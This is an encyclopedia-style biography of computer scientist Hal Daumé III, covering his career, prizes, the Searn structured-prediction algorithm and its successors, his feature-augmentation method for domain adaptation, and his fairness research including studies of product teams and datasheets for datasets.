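# Hal Daumé III: his career from structured prediction to directing the TRAILS Institute

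## Education, posts, collaborators and honors

Hal Daumé III is an American computer scientist who studies how computers learn to process human language and how the resulting systems affect the people who depend on them. He is the Volpi-Cupal Professor of Computer Science at the University of Maryland, College Park, where he directs the federally funded Institute for Trustworthy AI in Law and Society (TRAILS) and the university's Artificial Intelligence Interdisciplinary Institute at Maryland (AIM). On his home page, *about me*, as of November 2026, he describes his group's aim as getting "humans and AI working better together". He made his name with learning algorithms in the 2000s. Since 2017, a large share of his work has concerned fairness, though how far this broke with his earlier work is debatable.

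Daumé's main field is natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computer science that builds systems to analyse or produce human language. A basic tool in NLP is the classifier, a learned function that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of labels, such as spam or not spam. Many language problems instead call for structured prediction, which is learning to predict an output made of many interdependent parts, such as the part-of-speech tags for a sentence. In "They can fish", "fish" is a verb if "can" is an auxiliary verb (they are able to fish), but a noun if "can" is the main verb (they put fish into tins). A classifier that looks at one word at a time may choose the auxiliary for "can" and the noun for "fish", which fits neither reading. Considering whole sentences is difficult because there are so many possible taggings. With 40 possible tags, a three-word sentence has 64,000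 taggings, and a twenty-word sentence has about 10³², far too many to score one by one. Daumé wrote his doctoral thesis on practical ways to deal with this problem.

### From mathematics to Maryland and Microsoft

Daumé earned a B.S. in mathematical sciences from Carnegie Mellon University in May 2001, according to his *Curriculum Vitae* (Daumé, 2023). Rami Grossberg was his adviser, and he also graded a set theory course there. His first paper, written with Eric Nyberg and published the same year, was about software for information retrieval. He then earned an M.S. (2003) and a Ph.D. (2006) in computer science from the University of Southern California. His doctoral adviser was Daniel Marcu of the university's Information Sciences Institute, where Daumé ran the weekly natural language seminar from 2001 to 2006. He spent the summer of 2003 as an intern at Microsoft Research.

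From July 2006 to June 2010, Daumé was an assistant professor in the School of Computing at the University of Utah. His two largest grants there were $404,000 for work on learning across several language tasks at once and $550,000 for statistical linguistic typology, the comparison of the world's languages by their structural features. He moved to the University of Maryland in July 2010 as an assistant professor, became an associate professor in 2013 and a full professor in 2018, and took up the Volpi-Cupal chair in 2019. His CV lists the chair's term as ending in 2024, but he still uses the title. From 2013 to 2017 he also directed the university's Computational Linguistics and Information Processing Laboratory (CLIP).

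In June 2017 he joined Microsoft Research in New York City as a senior principal researcher. He was at first on leave from Maryland but later held both jobs. An older profile, Maryland Language Science Center's *Hal Daume III*, places him in the company's "machine learning and fairness groups". Human-Computer Interaction Lab's *Featured Faculty*, an undated profile from when he held both jobs, includes his own rough account of how he divided his research time: 40% on building useful tools, mostly involving language, 40% on the social implications of the technology and ways to reduce its harms, 10% on doing both together, and 10% on whatever else excited him. These figures suggest that he was still building tools alongside his work on fairness.

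Daumé's interest in fairness predates his job at Microsoft. He gave a talk called "Bias in AI" at a diversity summit in Maryland in November 2016, seven months before he started there, and he had been on his department's diversity committee since 2014. His teaching changed later. Up to 2019 he taught artificial intelligence, machine learning, reinforcement learning and computational linguistics. His later courses included "Just Machine Learning" in 2021, "Human-AI Interaction" in 2022, "Trustworthy Machine Learning" in 2023 and, in spring 2024, "You and I, and Generative AI", a general-education course with an expected enrollment of 150.

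Daumé most likely left Microsoft between 2 April and 19 November 2024, though these dates have to be inferred from the wording of web pages. His CV of 17 December 2023 lists the post as current, as does a biography he last updated on 2 April 2024. His home page, last updated on 19 November 2024, describes him as "formerly" at Microsoft. The November bound is firm, but the April one is less certain because people forget to revise their biographies. For example, *Hal Daumé III*, his profile at the university's Institute for Advanced Computer Studies (UMIACS), credits him with directing AIM, which the university launched only in April 2024, but still places him at Microsoft, contrary to his own site.

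### Collaborators and former students

Daumé wrote most of his early papers with Marcu. From 2002 they published on shortening and summarising documents, adapting classifiers from one kind of text to another, and structured prediction. John Langford, a machine-learning researcher, joined them for Searn, an algorithm that reduces structured prediction to ordinary classification. Langford and Daumé then kept working on similar problems for more than a decade, giving two tutorials on them in 2015 and publishing together as late as 2019.

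At Maryland, his closest collaborator for years was Jordan Boyd-Graber, who has since moved to Nanyang Technological University. They worked on programs that answer quiz questions as the clues arrive, and on simultaneous interpretation, where a system must start translating before the speaker finishes the sentence. In a 2016 paper, they and their student He He compared translated text with human interpreters' output. The interpreters saved time by dividing sentences into segments and switching to the passive voice, and limited memory led them to generalise or omit some content. Quiz answering and simultaneous interpretation both require decisions based on incomplete input, which makes them closely related to Daumé's algorithmic work of the previous decade.

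Daumé and Marine Carpuat, now a professor of computer science at Maryland, have worked together on machine translation, with increasing attention to the people it affects. In 2013 they measured the errors that translation systems make in unfamiliar kinds of text. Ten years later they were studying social bias in the mistranslation of people's names. In *An Interdisciplinary Approach to Human-Centered Machine Translation* (2025), Carpuat, Asscher, Bali and colleagues, including Daumé, argued for designing translation tools around users who cannot easily judge whether the output is reliable.

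Hanna Wallach and Jennifer Wortman Vaughan were his main collaborators on fairness research during his Microsoft years, including a proposal for documenting datasets and a study of what product teams need to build fairer systems. The three also worked on how to explain a model's output to people. Katie Shilton of Maryland has been a frequent collaborator since 2021, when the two began a $780,000 National Science Foundation project on designing automated content moderation with the communities it affects. She is also a co-investigator on the TRAILS grant. Daumé's *publications (by date)* lists two papers by the pair in 2026, one on volunteer moderators on Reddit and one on job seekers with disabilities who face AI-run hiring interviews.

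Several of his former students and postdocs now run their own groups. The *People* page of the Computational Linguistics and Information Processing lab lists their current posts. He He (Ph.D. 2016) is an assistant professor at New York University, and Snigdha Chaturvedi (Ph.D. 2016) is an associate professor at the University of North Carolina at Chapel Hill. Mohit Iyyer (Ph.D. 2017) taught at the University of Massachusetts Amherst before returning to Maryland as an associate professor. Kianté Brantley (Ph.D. 2022) is an assistant professor at Harvard. Jieyu Zhao, a former postdoc, is an assistant professor at the University of Southern California, where Daumé earned his doctorate.

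### Prizes

Researchers in NLP and machine learning publish mainly at conferences, where papers are full, refereed publications, whereas most sciences give the most weight to journal articles. The main venues are the meetings of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) and its regional chapters (NAACL for North America, EACL for Europe, AACL for Asia and the Pacific) and, for machine learning, NeurIPS and ICML. Daumé puts their acceptance rate at roughly 25% and considers it generally harder to publish a paper there than in a journal, though with more luck involved. Very few of the accepted papers win a best-paper prize, which is why researchers list these prizes so prominently.

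| Year and venue | Prize | Work | Co-authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2009, ECML (European machine learning conference) | Best paper | *A geometric view of conjugate priors* | Arvind Agarwal |
| 2011, CEAS (conference on e-mail and spam) | Best paper | *Using Classifier Cascades for Scalable E-Mail Classification* | Jay Pujara, Lise Getoor |
| 2015, NeurIPS | Best demonstration | *Interactive Incremental Question Answering* | Jordan Boyd-Graber, Mohit Iyyer, He He |
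| 2016, NAACL | Best paper | *Feuding Families and Former Friends* | Mohit Iyyer, Anupam Guha, Snigdha Chaturvedi, Jordan Boyd-Graber |
| 2017, ACL | Test-of-time nomination | *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (2007) | None |
| 2018, ACL | Best paper | *Learning to Ask Good Questions* | Sudha Rao |
| 2020, WNGT workshop at ACL | Best paper | *Meta-learning for Few-Shot NMT Adaptation* | Amr Sharaf, Hany Hassan |
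| 2022, AACL-IJCNLP | Best paper or best theme paper | *What's Different between Visual Question Answering for Machine "Understanding" Versus for Accessibility?* | Yang Trista Cao, Kyle Seelman, Kyungjun Lee |
| 2022, ACL | Test of time | *Midge* (2012) | Margaret Mitchell and eight others |
| 2025, ML4H workshop (machine learning for health) | Best paper | *Balancing Safety and Helpfulness in Healthcare AI Assistants* | Huy Nghiem and four others |

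The CV lists the 2022 AACL-IJCNLP prize as "best paper" in one place and "best theme paper", a narrower honor, in another. Its record of the ECML prize is less clear. The publication list has *A geometric view of conjugate priors* as a 2010 journal article and puts the best-paper tag beside a different paper by the same two authors, from another conference in 2009. Daumé's later biographies all give "ECML 2009", so the tag is probably a mistake.

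In the 2018 ACL winner, Rao and Daumé set out to build a system that could ask a useful clarifying question about a post on a technical help forum. They collected about 77,000 posts from three StackExchange sites, each with a clarifying question and its answer, and trained a neural network to rank candidate questions by how useful the expected answer would be. The network did significantly better than the baselines on 500 examples that experts had judged. *Midge*, the test-of-time winner, generated English descriptions of pictures from the objects that vision software had detected in them, years before image captioning became a routine feature of AI models.

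Eight of the ten works in the table have at least one of Daumé's doctoral students as an author. The table includes none of the fairness papers he wrote with Wallach and Wortman Vaughan. Most of the awards recognize his work on algorithms and language models, but the two latest best papers concern two groups for whom wrong answers have consequences, patients and people who rely on image descriptions for access. The 2025 paper, on medical chatbots, reports gains of up to 42% on safety measures for detecting harmful queries, with some increase in refusals of harmless questions.

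His other honors are more modest. Google (2009 and 2014), Amazon (2016) and Facebook (2016) gave him research awards, in effect grants, of $25,000 to $65,000. In April 2024 he was one of more than 200 people recognized at the University of Maryland's Research Excellence Celebration (Zewdu, 2024, *Hal Daumé III Honored at 2024 Maryland Research Excellence Celebration*). The philanthropy Schmidt Sciences lists him under its Science of Trustworthy AI program (Schmidt Sciences, *Hal Daumé III*). He was not among the 11 new fellows that the ACL (2025) announced, and his current biography mentions no fellowship of a learned society (Daumé, *cv + bio*).

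In his CV, Daumé declined to number his papers or report citations, saying that neither is a meaningful or unbiased measure of a work's impact. His current home page does list "283 papers (h-index 72)", but as part of a mock character sheet from a role-playing game. An h-index of 72 means that 72 of the papers have at least 72 citations each.

### Textbook, blog, software and service

Daumé has published free teaching material. He wrote *Yet Another Haskell Tutorial* (2002), an introduction to a programming language popular with mathematically minded programmers, before his open-source online textbook, *A Course in Machine Learning*. He has also written a research blog on natural language processing since 2006, the year he finished his doctorate.

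His early software had a similar purpose. MEGAM, a program for training a common type of probabilistic classifier, passed 20,000 downloads, and HBC, which compiles a description of a statistical model into runnable C code, passed 6,000. He later turned to Vowpal Wabbit, a learning program that Langford originally developed, and his additions included its tools for structured prediction. These tools had practical value, since a method like Searn is of little use to people who would have to build it from scratch.

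He was program co-chair of NAACL in 2013 with Katrin Kirchhoff and of ICML in 2020 with Aarti Singh, and led NAACL's executive board from 2014 to 2016. At NeurIPS 2018 he and Katherine Heller were the first diversity and inclusion chairs. Program chairs oversee peer review, which Daumé has also studied. He and Singh published two studies of novice reviewers in 2021 with Ivan Stelmakh and Nihar Shah, one of them on novices' bias against papers that another venue had rejected. In *Causal Effect of Group Diversity on Redundancy and Coverage in Peer-Reviewing* (2024), Daumé and three co-authors used data from a conference with about 5,000 submissions to study whether a more varied set of reviewers evaluates a paper better. They found that reviewers who differed in topic, seniority or publication network together covered more of the paper or of the review criteria, but found no such gain from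 mixing reviewers from different organisations or countries.

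## Early algorithms: learning to search and adapting to new kinds of text

Two of Daumé's early papers, both published while he was at Utah, each turn a hard learning problem into ordinary classification, which existing software already handled well. One introduced Searn, his algorithm for structured prediction. The other dealt with domain adaptation, which means using plentiful labelled data from one kind of text to do better on another kind that has little.

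### Why structured prediction was hard

In the early 2000s, the leading methods for structured prediction scored whole outputs and searched for the one with the highest score. In *Search-based Structured Prediction* (2009), Daumé, Langford and Marcu explained the limits of this approach. A conditional random field (CRF), a popular method of this type, scores each tagging using pieces of evidence called features. If each feature concerns only one tag or two neighbouring tags, a program can find the best tagging quickly by working along the sentence and keeping only the best route to each tag. For a twenty-word sentence with 40 possible tags, this takes about 20 × 40² = 32,000 steps instead of 10³². Features that link distant words make this shortcut slow or useless.

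The loss, a number that measures how wrong an output is, also had to break into local pieces. The number of wrong tags does, because each word adds its own 0 or 1, but it can be a poor measure. When a system looks for gene names, most words belong to no name, so a system that finds nothing can score better than one that finds some names and gets others wrong. The F-score avoids this by penalising both missed names and false ones, but it depends on the whole output.

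Systems that built an output one piece at a time had more freedom, since each decision could draw on any earlier one. But they were trained to choose each tag given the correct tags before it, while in use they had only their own guesses. Daumé and his co-authors cited Matti Kääriäinen's result that, for some sequences with two possible labels, a classifier with error rate ε on correct histories makes an expected T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)ᵀ⁺¹)/4ε + ½ errors over T steps. If ε is 1% and T is 100, that comes to about 29 errors, where one might have expected only one.

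As a doctoral student, Daumé had already written in the abstract of a talk called *Learning in Search* that hard language problems often require approximate search to produce an output, but that learning methods rarely took this into account. Searn addresses this problem by making the search part of the training.

### How Searn works

Searn treats an output as a series of decisions. A policy is a rule that picks the next action given the current state. Here the state is the input plus the pieces of output already chosen, and the action is the next piece. Training goes as follows:

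1. Start with an initial policy that sees the right answers in the training data and picks the best next piece, even after an earlier mistake.
2. Run the current policy on every training sentence and record the states it passes through.
3. At each state, try every action and let the current policy complete the output. An action's cost is the extra loss it leads to, compared with the best action at that state.
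4. Train a cost-sensitive classifier on these examples, which is a classifier that tries to keep the total cost of its choices low.
5. Mix the new classifier into the policy. At each decision, the policy uses the new classifier with probability β and the old policy otherwise.
6. Repeat from step 2 until the initial policy has little influence, then remove it, since new sentences come without right answers.

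In "They can fish", meaning that they are able to fish, the right tags are pronoun, auxiliary and main verb. The loss is the number of wrong tags, and β is 0.2. In the first round, the initial policy tags everything correctly. When Searn tries each tag for "can", auxiliary leads to a loss of 0. Main verb and noun each lead to a loss of 1, because the initial policy still tags "fish" correctly afterwards. Suppose the first classifier learns from phrases like "eat fish" to tag "fish" as a noun after a main verb and as a verb otherwise.

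In the second round, this classifier makes about one decision in five. If Searn tries main verb for "can", there is now a 20% chance that the classifier will tag "fish" and get it wrong, so the expected loss is 1 + 0.2 = 1.2. The expected loss for noun is still only 1, because the classifier would then tag "fish" correctly. If later classifiers make the same mistake, the expected loss for main verb reaches 1.89 by the eleventh round, when the initial policy's share of decisions has fallen to 0.8¹⁰, or 11%. The expected losses gradually come to include the later errors that each error causes.

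The policy also reaches new states. If the first classifier mistakes "can" for a main verb, some runs in the second round will repeat the mistake. Searn then creates a training example for "fish" with the wrong tag before it, assigning a loss of 0 to main verb and 1 to noun. Training on correct taggings alone would never produce this example.

Completing every output many times is slow, so Daumé and colleagues also offered the shortcut of assuming that the initial policy will make all the remaining decisions. With this shortcut, the cost of "main verb" in the example would stay at 1. They used the shortcut in their tagging experiments, so any benefit from repeated rounds there must have come from the states that the policy visited.

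### What the guarantee promises

Let T be the number of decisions in the longest example. With β = 1/T³ and at most 2T³ ln T rounds, Searn finds a policy whose expected loss L satisfies

L(final) ≤ L(initial) + 2ℓT ln T + c(1 + ln T)/T

where ℓ is the average cost-sensitive loss of the classifiers trained along the way and c is the expected loss of the worst possible output. In words, the final policy is not much worse than the initial one, provided that the classification problems Searn creates are easy, as Daumé (2009), in *Unsupervised Search-based Structured Prediction*, put it. The initial policy's loss is typically zero. The result holds for any classifier and any loss, however large the search space.

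The proof depends on a small β. Searn computes each action's cost as if the old policy made all the other decisions. If β is tiny, the new classifier rarely makes more than one decision in a sentence, and the recorded costs are accurate. When it does make two or more, the proof assumes the worst possible loss. One round therefore adds at most Tβℓ + ½β²T²c to the loss, where ℓ is that round's classifier loss. Adding up the rounds gives the bound.

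The bound is loose. For a twenty-word sentence, with a perfect initial policy and ℓ of 0.01, the second term allows 1.2 wrong tags and the third allows 4.0. The bound also requires about 48,000 rounds. In practice, the authors used held-out data to choose β and to decide when to stop.

### Results

Daumé and his co-authors tested Searn on four labelling tasks: reading handwritten words, finding names in Spanish news text, dividing English sentences into phrases ("chunking"), and performing chunking and part-of-speech tagging jointly. The table gives the best score in each group of methods. The handwriting and joint-task scores are percentages of correct labels, and the others are F-scores.

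| Task | Best plain classifier | Best rival structured method | Best Searn version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwriting, small training set | 82.63 | 87.00 | 87.55 |
| Handwriting, large training set | 82.52 | 74.12 | 90.91 |
| Spanish names, small training set | 93.74 | 94.94 | 95.91 |
| Spanish names, large training set | 97.31 | 95.32 | 98.17 |
| Chunking | 86.09 | 94.77 | 94.47 |
| Chunking and tagging | 93.94 | 96.48 | 96.98 |

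Searn was outperformed only on chunking, by a CRF with somewhat different features. Its largest leads over other structured methods came on the large training sets, partly because the strongest of those methods were too slow to handle that much data. Daumé and his coauthors advised taking the results "with a grain of salt", since sequence labelling is easy and plain classifiers already do well at it.

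Summarisation was a harder test. Given 25 documents and a query, the system had to write a summary of up to 250 words. It built each sentence outward from its main word, so that "the man ate a big sandwich with pickles" could become "the man ate a sandwich". Daumé and his co-authors scored each summary by how many word pairs it shared with human-written ones. Searn scored 0.0824 and the best system from the 2005 competition scored 0.0725, but Searn had better-matched training data. When they adjusted for this, the competitor's score rose to 0.0789. No rival structured method could handle the task, which is stronger evidence of Searn's generality than its small margins on tagging.

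### Weaknesses and replies

The paper acknowledged two weaknesses in Searn. Each new classifier trains on the output of earlier ones, which make fewer mistakes on their own training data than on new text. The states Searn sees in training can therefore still contain fewer errors than those it reaches later. Also, if the training labels are noisy, the initial policy is optimal only for those noisy labels.

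Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, also objected that Searn needs many rounds and ends with a random mixture of classifiers, some worse than others, which can make its behaviour unstable. Their alternative, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), runs the current policy, gets the right action from an expert for each state it visits, adds these answers to all the earlier data and trains a new classifier on everything. It produces a single classifier with no randomness. The number of rounds grows nearly in proportion to T, compared with Searn's T³ ln T.

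DAgger's guarantee needs a stronger assumption about the learning algorithm, whose average loss must approach that of the best fixed policy in hindsight. DAgger also records only which action is right, whereas Searn records how much each wrong action adds to the loss.

In tests on the video game Super Mario Bros., DAgger outperformed every version of Searn tested. Ordinary training on an expert's play left Mario stuck against obstacles, because the expert always jumped early and never showed how to get free. On handwriting recognition, DAgger reached 85.5% accuracy, but well-tuned versions of Searn did about as well. The authors thought mistakes had less chance to build up in this task because only one feature, the previous letter, depended on the policy's earlier choices.

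Both methods still depend on a good teacher. Searn's guarantee compares the final policy with the initial one, which is of little use if the initial policy is poor. Daumé and Langford took up this problem with three colleagues in *Learning to Search Better than Your Teacher* (Chang, Krishnamurthy and colleagues, 2015), which gives the example of a website whose owner already has rules for laying out its pages and would gain nothing from a system that learned to do almost as well as those rules.

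Their algorithm, LOLS, always uses the learned policy to reach a state. After each trial action, it completes the output with the teacher's policy with some probability, one half in the experiments, and with the learned policy otherwise. LOLS can therefore find actions that work well when followed by the learned policy's decisions, even if the teacher would have followed them with worse ones. Chang and colleagues proved that the learned policy either competes with the teacher and is nearly impossible to improve by changing a single decision, or is substantially better than the teacher. They also proved that reaching a policy that no single change can improve may take a number of updates exponential in T.

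The gains were largest in parsing, where the program must link each word to the word it depends on. With an optimal teacher, LOLS got 90.5% of the links right and Searn 84.0%. The evidence for LOLS is strong mainly where the teacher is poor. With a teacher that chose arbitrary legal actions, LOLS still got 89.4% and Searn fell to 63.4%. Chang and colleagues wrote that LOLS significantly outperformed Searn on all their tasks, but in their own results for part-of-speech tagging, Searn scored higher, 94.88% to 94.13%.

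### Adapting to new kinds of text

Tagging and parsing programs of the 2000s usually learned from newspaper text and did worse on other kinds of text. In 2006, Daumé and Marcu proposed a remedy that worked well but was complicated and slow to train. In *Frustratingly Easy Domain Adaptation* (2007), which later received a test-of-time nomination, Daumé replaced it with a change to the data that took ten lines of Perl code.

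The method makes three copies of every feature: a general one, one for the source domain (the kind of text with plentiful labels) and one for the target domain (the kind the classifier is meant to handle). If x is the original list of features, a source example becomes ⟨x, x, 0⟩ and a target example becomes ⟨x, 0, x⟩, where 0 is a list of zeros. Any standard classifier can then train on all the data together. It can learn patterns common to both domains through the general copy and patterns specific to one domain through that domain's copy.

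In Daumé's example, the source domain is the *Wall Street Journal* and the target domain is reviews of computer hardware. "The" is a determiner in both, but "monitor" is more likely to be a verb in the newspaper and a noun in the reviews. If the only features are "the word is *the*" and "the word is *monitor*", then the feature vector x for "monitor" is ⟨0, 1⟩. It becomes ⟨0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0⟩ in the newspaper and ⟨0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 1⟩ in a review. A classifier can give "verb" a weight of 1 on the fourth number and "noun" a weight of 1 on the sixth, so that "monitor" is tagged differently in each domain. It can put the weight for "determiner" on the general copy of "the", which applies to both domains. With K domains, the method makes K + 1 copies of the features.

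Daumé used Searn for all the experiments, with a simple classifier inside it. The table shows error rates in percent on four of the test sets.

| Target text | Source data only | Target data only | Both pooled | Augmented features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PubMed abstracts, tagging | 12.02 | 4.15 | 5.43 | 3.61 |
| CoNLL news, finding names | 2.49 | 2.95 | 1.80 | 1.76 |
| Brown corpus, all sections, chunking | 6.35 | 5.75 | 4.80 | 4.65 |
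| Brown corpus, section br-cm, chunking | 3.57 | 6.59 | 3.14 | 4.89 |

The method's strongest result was on PubMed. The newspaper supplied about 950,000 labelled examples and the medical abstracts 11,000, and training on both together did worse than training on the abstracts alone. Feature augmentation came first or statistically tied for first in 12 of the 20 tests. In the eight tests it lost, the target was a single section of the Brown corpus, a collection of varied American English.

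Daumé noticed that in all eight cases where the method lost, source data alone did better than target data alone. He suggested that the two kinds of text were so similar in these cases that separate copies of the features were unlikely to help. Users can make this comparison before trying the method, but it would have misled them on CoNLL, where source data also did better and augmentation still did well. Daumé had proof that the method does not make learning harder, but not that it makes learning easier.

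### What replaced them, and what survives

Both papers belong to an earlier period of NLP. Their classifiers relied on features that researchers designed by hand, such as prefixes, capital letters and lists of names, whereas neural networks learn their own. In *Domain Adaptation for Neural Networks by Parameter Augmentation*, Watanabe, Hashimoto and Tsuruoka (2016) still counted Daumé's method among the best for domain adaptation with labelled data, but found that it could not be applied directly to neural networks. They adapted his idea by splitting the weights in a network's final layer into general, source and target parts. They compared this with fine-tuning, a standard approach by then, in which a network trains first on the source data and then on the target data. On captions for photographs of food, their method scored 42.8 on a measure of caption quality, against 39.8 for fine-tuning.

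Pretrained language models, which first learn from very large amounts of general text, made labelled source data less important. *On-Policy Distillation*, from the AI company Thinking Machines Lab, describes a standard sequence in which pre-training teaches general abilities, "mid-training" adds knowledge of a field, such as medicine, or of a company's documents, and post-training shapes behaviour.

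The problem that Searn addressed has outlasted the algorithm. A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so it is a policy in Searn's sense. A model trained only on other people's text can go astray after its own first mistake, a problem researchers call exposure bias. One current remedy is on-policy distillation, in which a small student model writes an answer and a stronger teacher model assesses each token given what the student has written so far. *A Survey of On-Policy Distillation for Large Language Models* (Song and Zheng, 2026) traces the method's motivation to DAgger, and Thinking Machines Lab also credits DAgger as an inspiration. The company cites results from the developers of Qwen3, a family of open models. One of their models scored 74.4% on a mathematics competition after 1,800 hours of processor time with this method, compared with 67.6% after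 17,920 hours of reinforcement learning.

Searn's influence on this work is mostly indirect, through DAgger. Searn tries every action and completes the output each time, which would be impractical for a model with tens of thousands of possible next tokens. LOLS has a more direct descendant in *Learning to Generate Better Than Your LLM* (2023), which adapts it to language models, replacing the random choice between teacher and learner with a period of learning from the teacher followed by reinforcement learning. *Retrieving from Your Own Mistakes* (2026), which uses DAgger to train a system that finds documents over several steps, also lists LOLS among related methods.

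The question of what to do when the teacher is unreliable, which motivated LOLS, has also come up again. Song and Zheng warn that even a capable teacher can mislead a student that has already made a mistake, because the teacher must then continue from text it would not have written. Searn's initial policy had less of this problem in simple tagging because it could look up the right answer.

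## Fairness research in the Microsoft years

On 7 November 2016, Daumé gave a twelve-minute talk on bias in AI that drew on his work on domain adaptation. He posted a version on his blog the next day as *Bias in ML, and Teaching AI* (2016). He warned readers that he was not an expert and had learned most of what he knew from other people's papers.

He described three ways for bias to enter a system, starting with the data. The problem that domain adaptation addresses, which statisticians call sample selection bias, also arises between groups of people. To illustrate this, he trained classifiers to tell positive from negative Amazon reviews in four product categories. Each misclassified about 10% of reviews in its own category. On reviews of kitchen appliances, classifiers trained on other products could make more than twice as many errors as one trained on kitchen reviews. The type of error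 also changed. Half the reviews in every category were positive, but a classifier trained on electronics labeled too few book reviews and too many kitchen reviews as positive. If the categories were groups of people and "positive" meant approving a loan, the same classifier would be too strict with one group and too lenient with another.

Bias can also come from the goal that designers set. A dating app that tries to maximise approving swipes will mostly show members of the largest group, and it loses little by serving smaller groups badly. The third source was feedback. Ravi Shroff and colleagues had built a model to advise New York police on whom to stop and search, and estimated that officers could make a tenth of the stops and still find about half the weapons. Daumé pointed out that officers might refer more or fewer people to such a system once they knew how it behaved, so its new data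 would differ from the data it had learned from. Searn dealt with a similar problem, since a policy's choices affect the situations that follow, though Daumé did not make the comparison.

### When and why his interests moved

Daumé has explained the change in several interviews. In *Human Imperfections in AI with Hal Daumé*, he told Moehring (2022) that he was drawn to technology ethics by realising that researchers could now build powerful and potentially beneficial systems but were not always doing so, and that some systems had unintended consequences. In Roadmap's *Hal Daumé III is a Language Person*, which UMIACS publicised in February 2024, he said he had long worked out of intellectual curiosity, but that "in the last five to 10 years" the technologies he had been building for fun had started to affect the world. That puts the change between about 2014 and 2019. In AI or Not's *Hal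 Daumé, Amy Cyphert and Pamela Isom*, recorded in February 2025, he linked the change to AI's move from universities into daily life, and said he was still thinking about how to advance the technology.

He gave all these accounts at least five years after the 2016 talk, but they fit what he wrote at the time about a year of headlines on automated decisions affecting people's safety and rights. He did not name the Microsoft job as a reason in any of these accounts. The job may still have mattered, because it put him in the same organisation as Hanna Wallach and Kate Crawford, whose work he had recommended in the blog post. By March 2018 he had written a paper with both of them.

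The topics of Daumé's talks changed more slowly than his research. All the talks from December 2016 to the end of 2019 that he lists in *speaking* are about learning algorithms and language generation. In 2020 he joined Wallach and three others for a session on what bias means and how to measure it, and most of his listed talks over the next two years were about fairness or the social effects of AI.

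In 2021 he also taught a course on fairness, "Just Machine Learning". About half the reading was political philosophy, which many of the computer science students found hard. He told Moehring that much of the philosophy was remote from the problems engineers face, and that critiques of particular technologies had been more useful. He also recalled a joke from graduate school, that in machine learning "God gives you a matrix" and your job is to do something with it. He had come to think the joke described working with data stripped of its context, which helps research but causes harm if engineers never put the context back. The criticism also applies to his early algorithms Searn and feature augmentation, which start from labelled examples and take the labels as given.

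### What product teams needed

An AI system causes a fairness-related harm when it harms some social groups more than others, or demeans or misrepresents them. Researchers call the harm allocative if the system withholds an opportunity or resource, such as a job, and representational if it reinforces a damaging association, for example by captioning photographs of female doctors as "nurse".

In *Improving Fairness in Machine Learning Systems*, Holstein, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) asked what builders of commercial systems needed to prevent such harms. Daumé was the third of five authors, and the project began while Kenneth Holstein was a summer intern at Microsoft Research. The team interviewed 35 people from 25 product teams at 10 major companies, then surveyed 267 practitioners. In most interviews, they asked people to recall a fairness problem and imagine that they could have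 asked an all-knowing oracle any question. This encouraged people to describe their needs without first judging whether a tool could meet them.

Most of the interviewees' teams looked to the data first, while most fairness researchers were working on adjusting algorithms and treating the dataset as fixed. Of the survey respondents, 21% were on teams that had tried to fix a fairness problem, and 73% of that group had collected more training data, the most common remedy. The right data could be hard to find. One team needed high-scoring essays by African American students to train an essay-scoring system, but had very few and wanted a way to find more without paying people to score every essay.

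Most methods for detecting unfairness also required developers to know each user's race or gender. Many teams had this information only for a whole school or region, if at all, and American schools often could not legally share it. One hiring team built a tool to guess people's sex and ethnicity from their names and internet addresses, but decided it was too unreliable to use.

Measuring unfairness was also difficult. Researchers had concentrated on allocative harms, which developers can measure by comparing error rates or decisions between groups. Teams working on search, chatbots and image captions often faced representational harms, for which they had no agreed measure. Even an obvious problem could be hard to correct. When one team tried to vary its image results for "CEO", which showed mostly white men, many users objected that the company was manipulating the results. The team with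 the "nurse" captions replaced both "doctor" and "nurse" with "healthcare professional", which removed the stereotype but made the captions less informative.

Teams often learned of problems only from customers or the press. Among respondents whose teams had found no fairness problems, 80% suspected that some might exist. Only 21% said their team gave fairness a lot or a great deal of priority, while 36% said it gave none. Daumé later told Moehring that the work often fell to one person who cared about it and did it on nights and weekends, without credit towards promotion. In some teams, the data scientist and the product manager each thought the other was handling fairness. The researchers could not tell them about the misunderstanding because the interviews were confidential.

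Holstein and colleagues found participants through personal contacts and approached teams that had already received bad publicity, so their sample was probably more concerned about fairness than the industry as a whole. This makes the percentages poor estimates for the industry, but it strengthens the finding about obstacles, since even motivated people ran into them. The survey's evidence about solutions is weaker. Majorities rated most of the proposed tools "very" or "extremely" useful, but they based their ratings on descriptions, and many of the tools did not exist.

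Daumé said that by 2022 some Microsoft teams had a person whose job was to watch for ethical problems, with support from researchers, lawyers and engineers elsewhere in the company. Daumé, who helped provide that support, called the arrangement imperfect but thought it was working better than anything the company had tried before.

### Datasheets for datasets

*Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) had proposed a remedy for one part of the data problem in March 2018. Daumé was the sixth of its seven authors. The proposal was to give machine learning datasets datasheets that record why and how the data was collected, what it contains and how people should use it. Manufacturers of electronic components already publish datasheets that give a part's operating characteristics and recommended uses.

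"Datasheets for Datasets" has seven groups of questions that roughly follow the life of a dataset. The table shows sample answers to one question from each group, for an invented dataset of 10,000 calls to a city's telephone helpline.

| Group | Example question | Invented answer |
|---|---|---|
| Motivation | Why did someone create the dataset? | To train a classifier that sends each caller to the right department |
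| Composition | Is the sample representative? | No. It covers weekday office hours only, and 96% of the calls are in English |
| Collection process | Did the people in it consent? | A recorded message let callers opt out, but they cannot withdraw later |
| Preprocessing, cleaning and labelling | Did the creators keep the raw data? | No. Clerks typed up the calls, corrected the grammar and deleted the recordings |
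| Uses | Are there tasks it is unsuitable for? | Testing whether a system understands different dialects |
| Distribution | Who can have it, and on what terms? | Universities, for non-commercial research |
| Maintenance | Will anyone update it? | The city's data office will add new calls every January |

Someone who saw only the finished transcripts might take them for the callers' own words and use them to show that a system worked for everyone in the city. They would learn from a datasheet that the clerks had corrected the callers' grammar, which removed the evidence needed to check that claim.

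Gebru and colleagues revised the questions for about a year. They wrote trial datasheets for two well-known datasets, one of faces and one of film reviews, and tried the questions on product teams at two large American technology companies. An early version had a separate group of legal and ethical questions, but the teams tended to avoid it, so the researchers moved those questions into the other groups. On the advice of lawyers, they also stopped asking whether a dataset complied with regulations and asked for the relevant facts instead.

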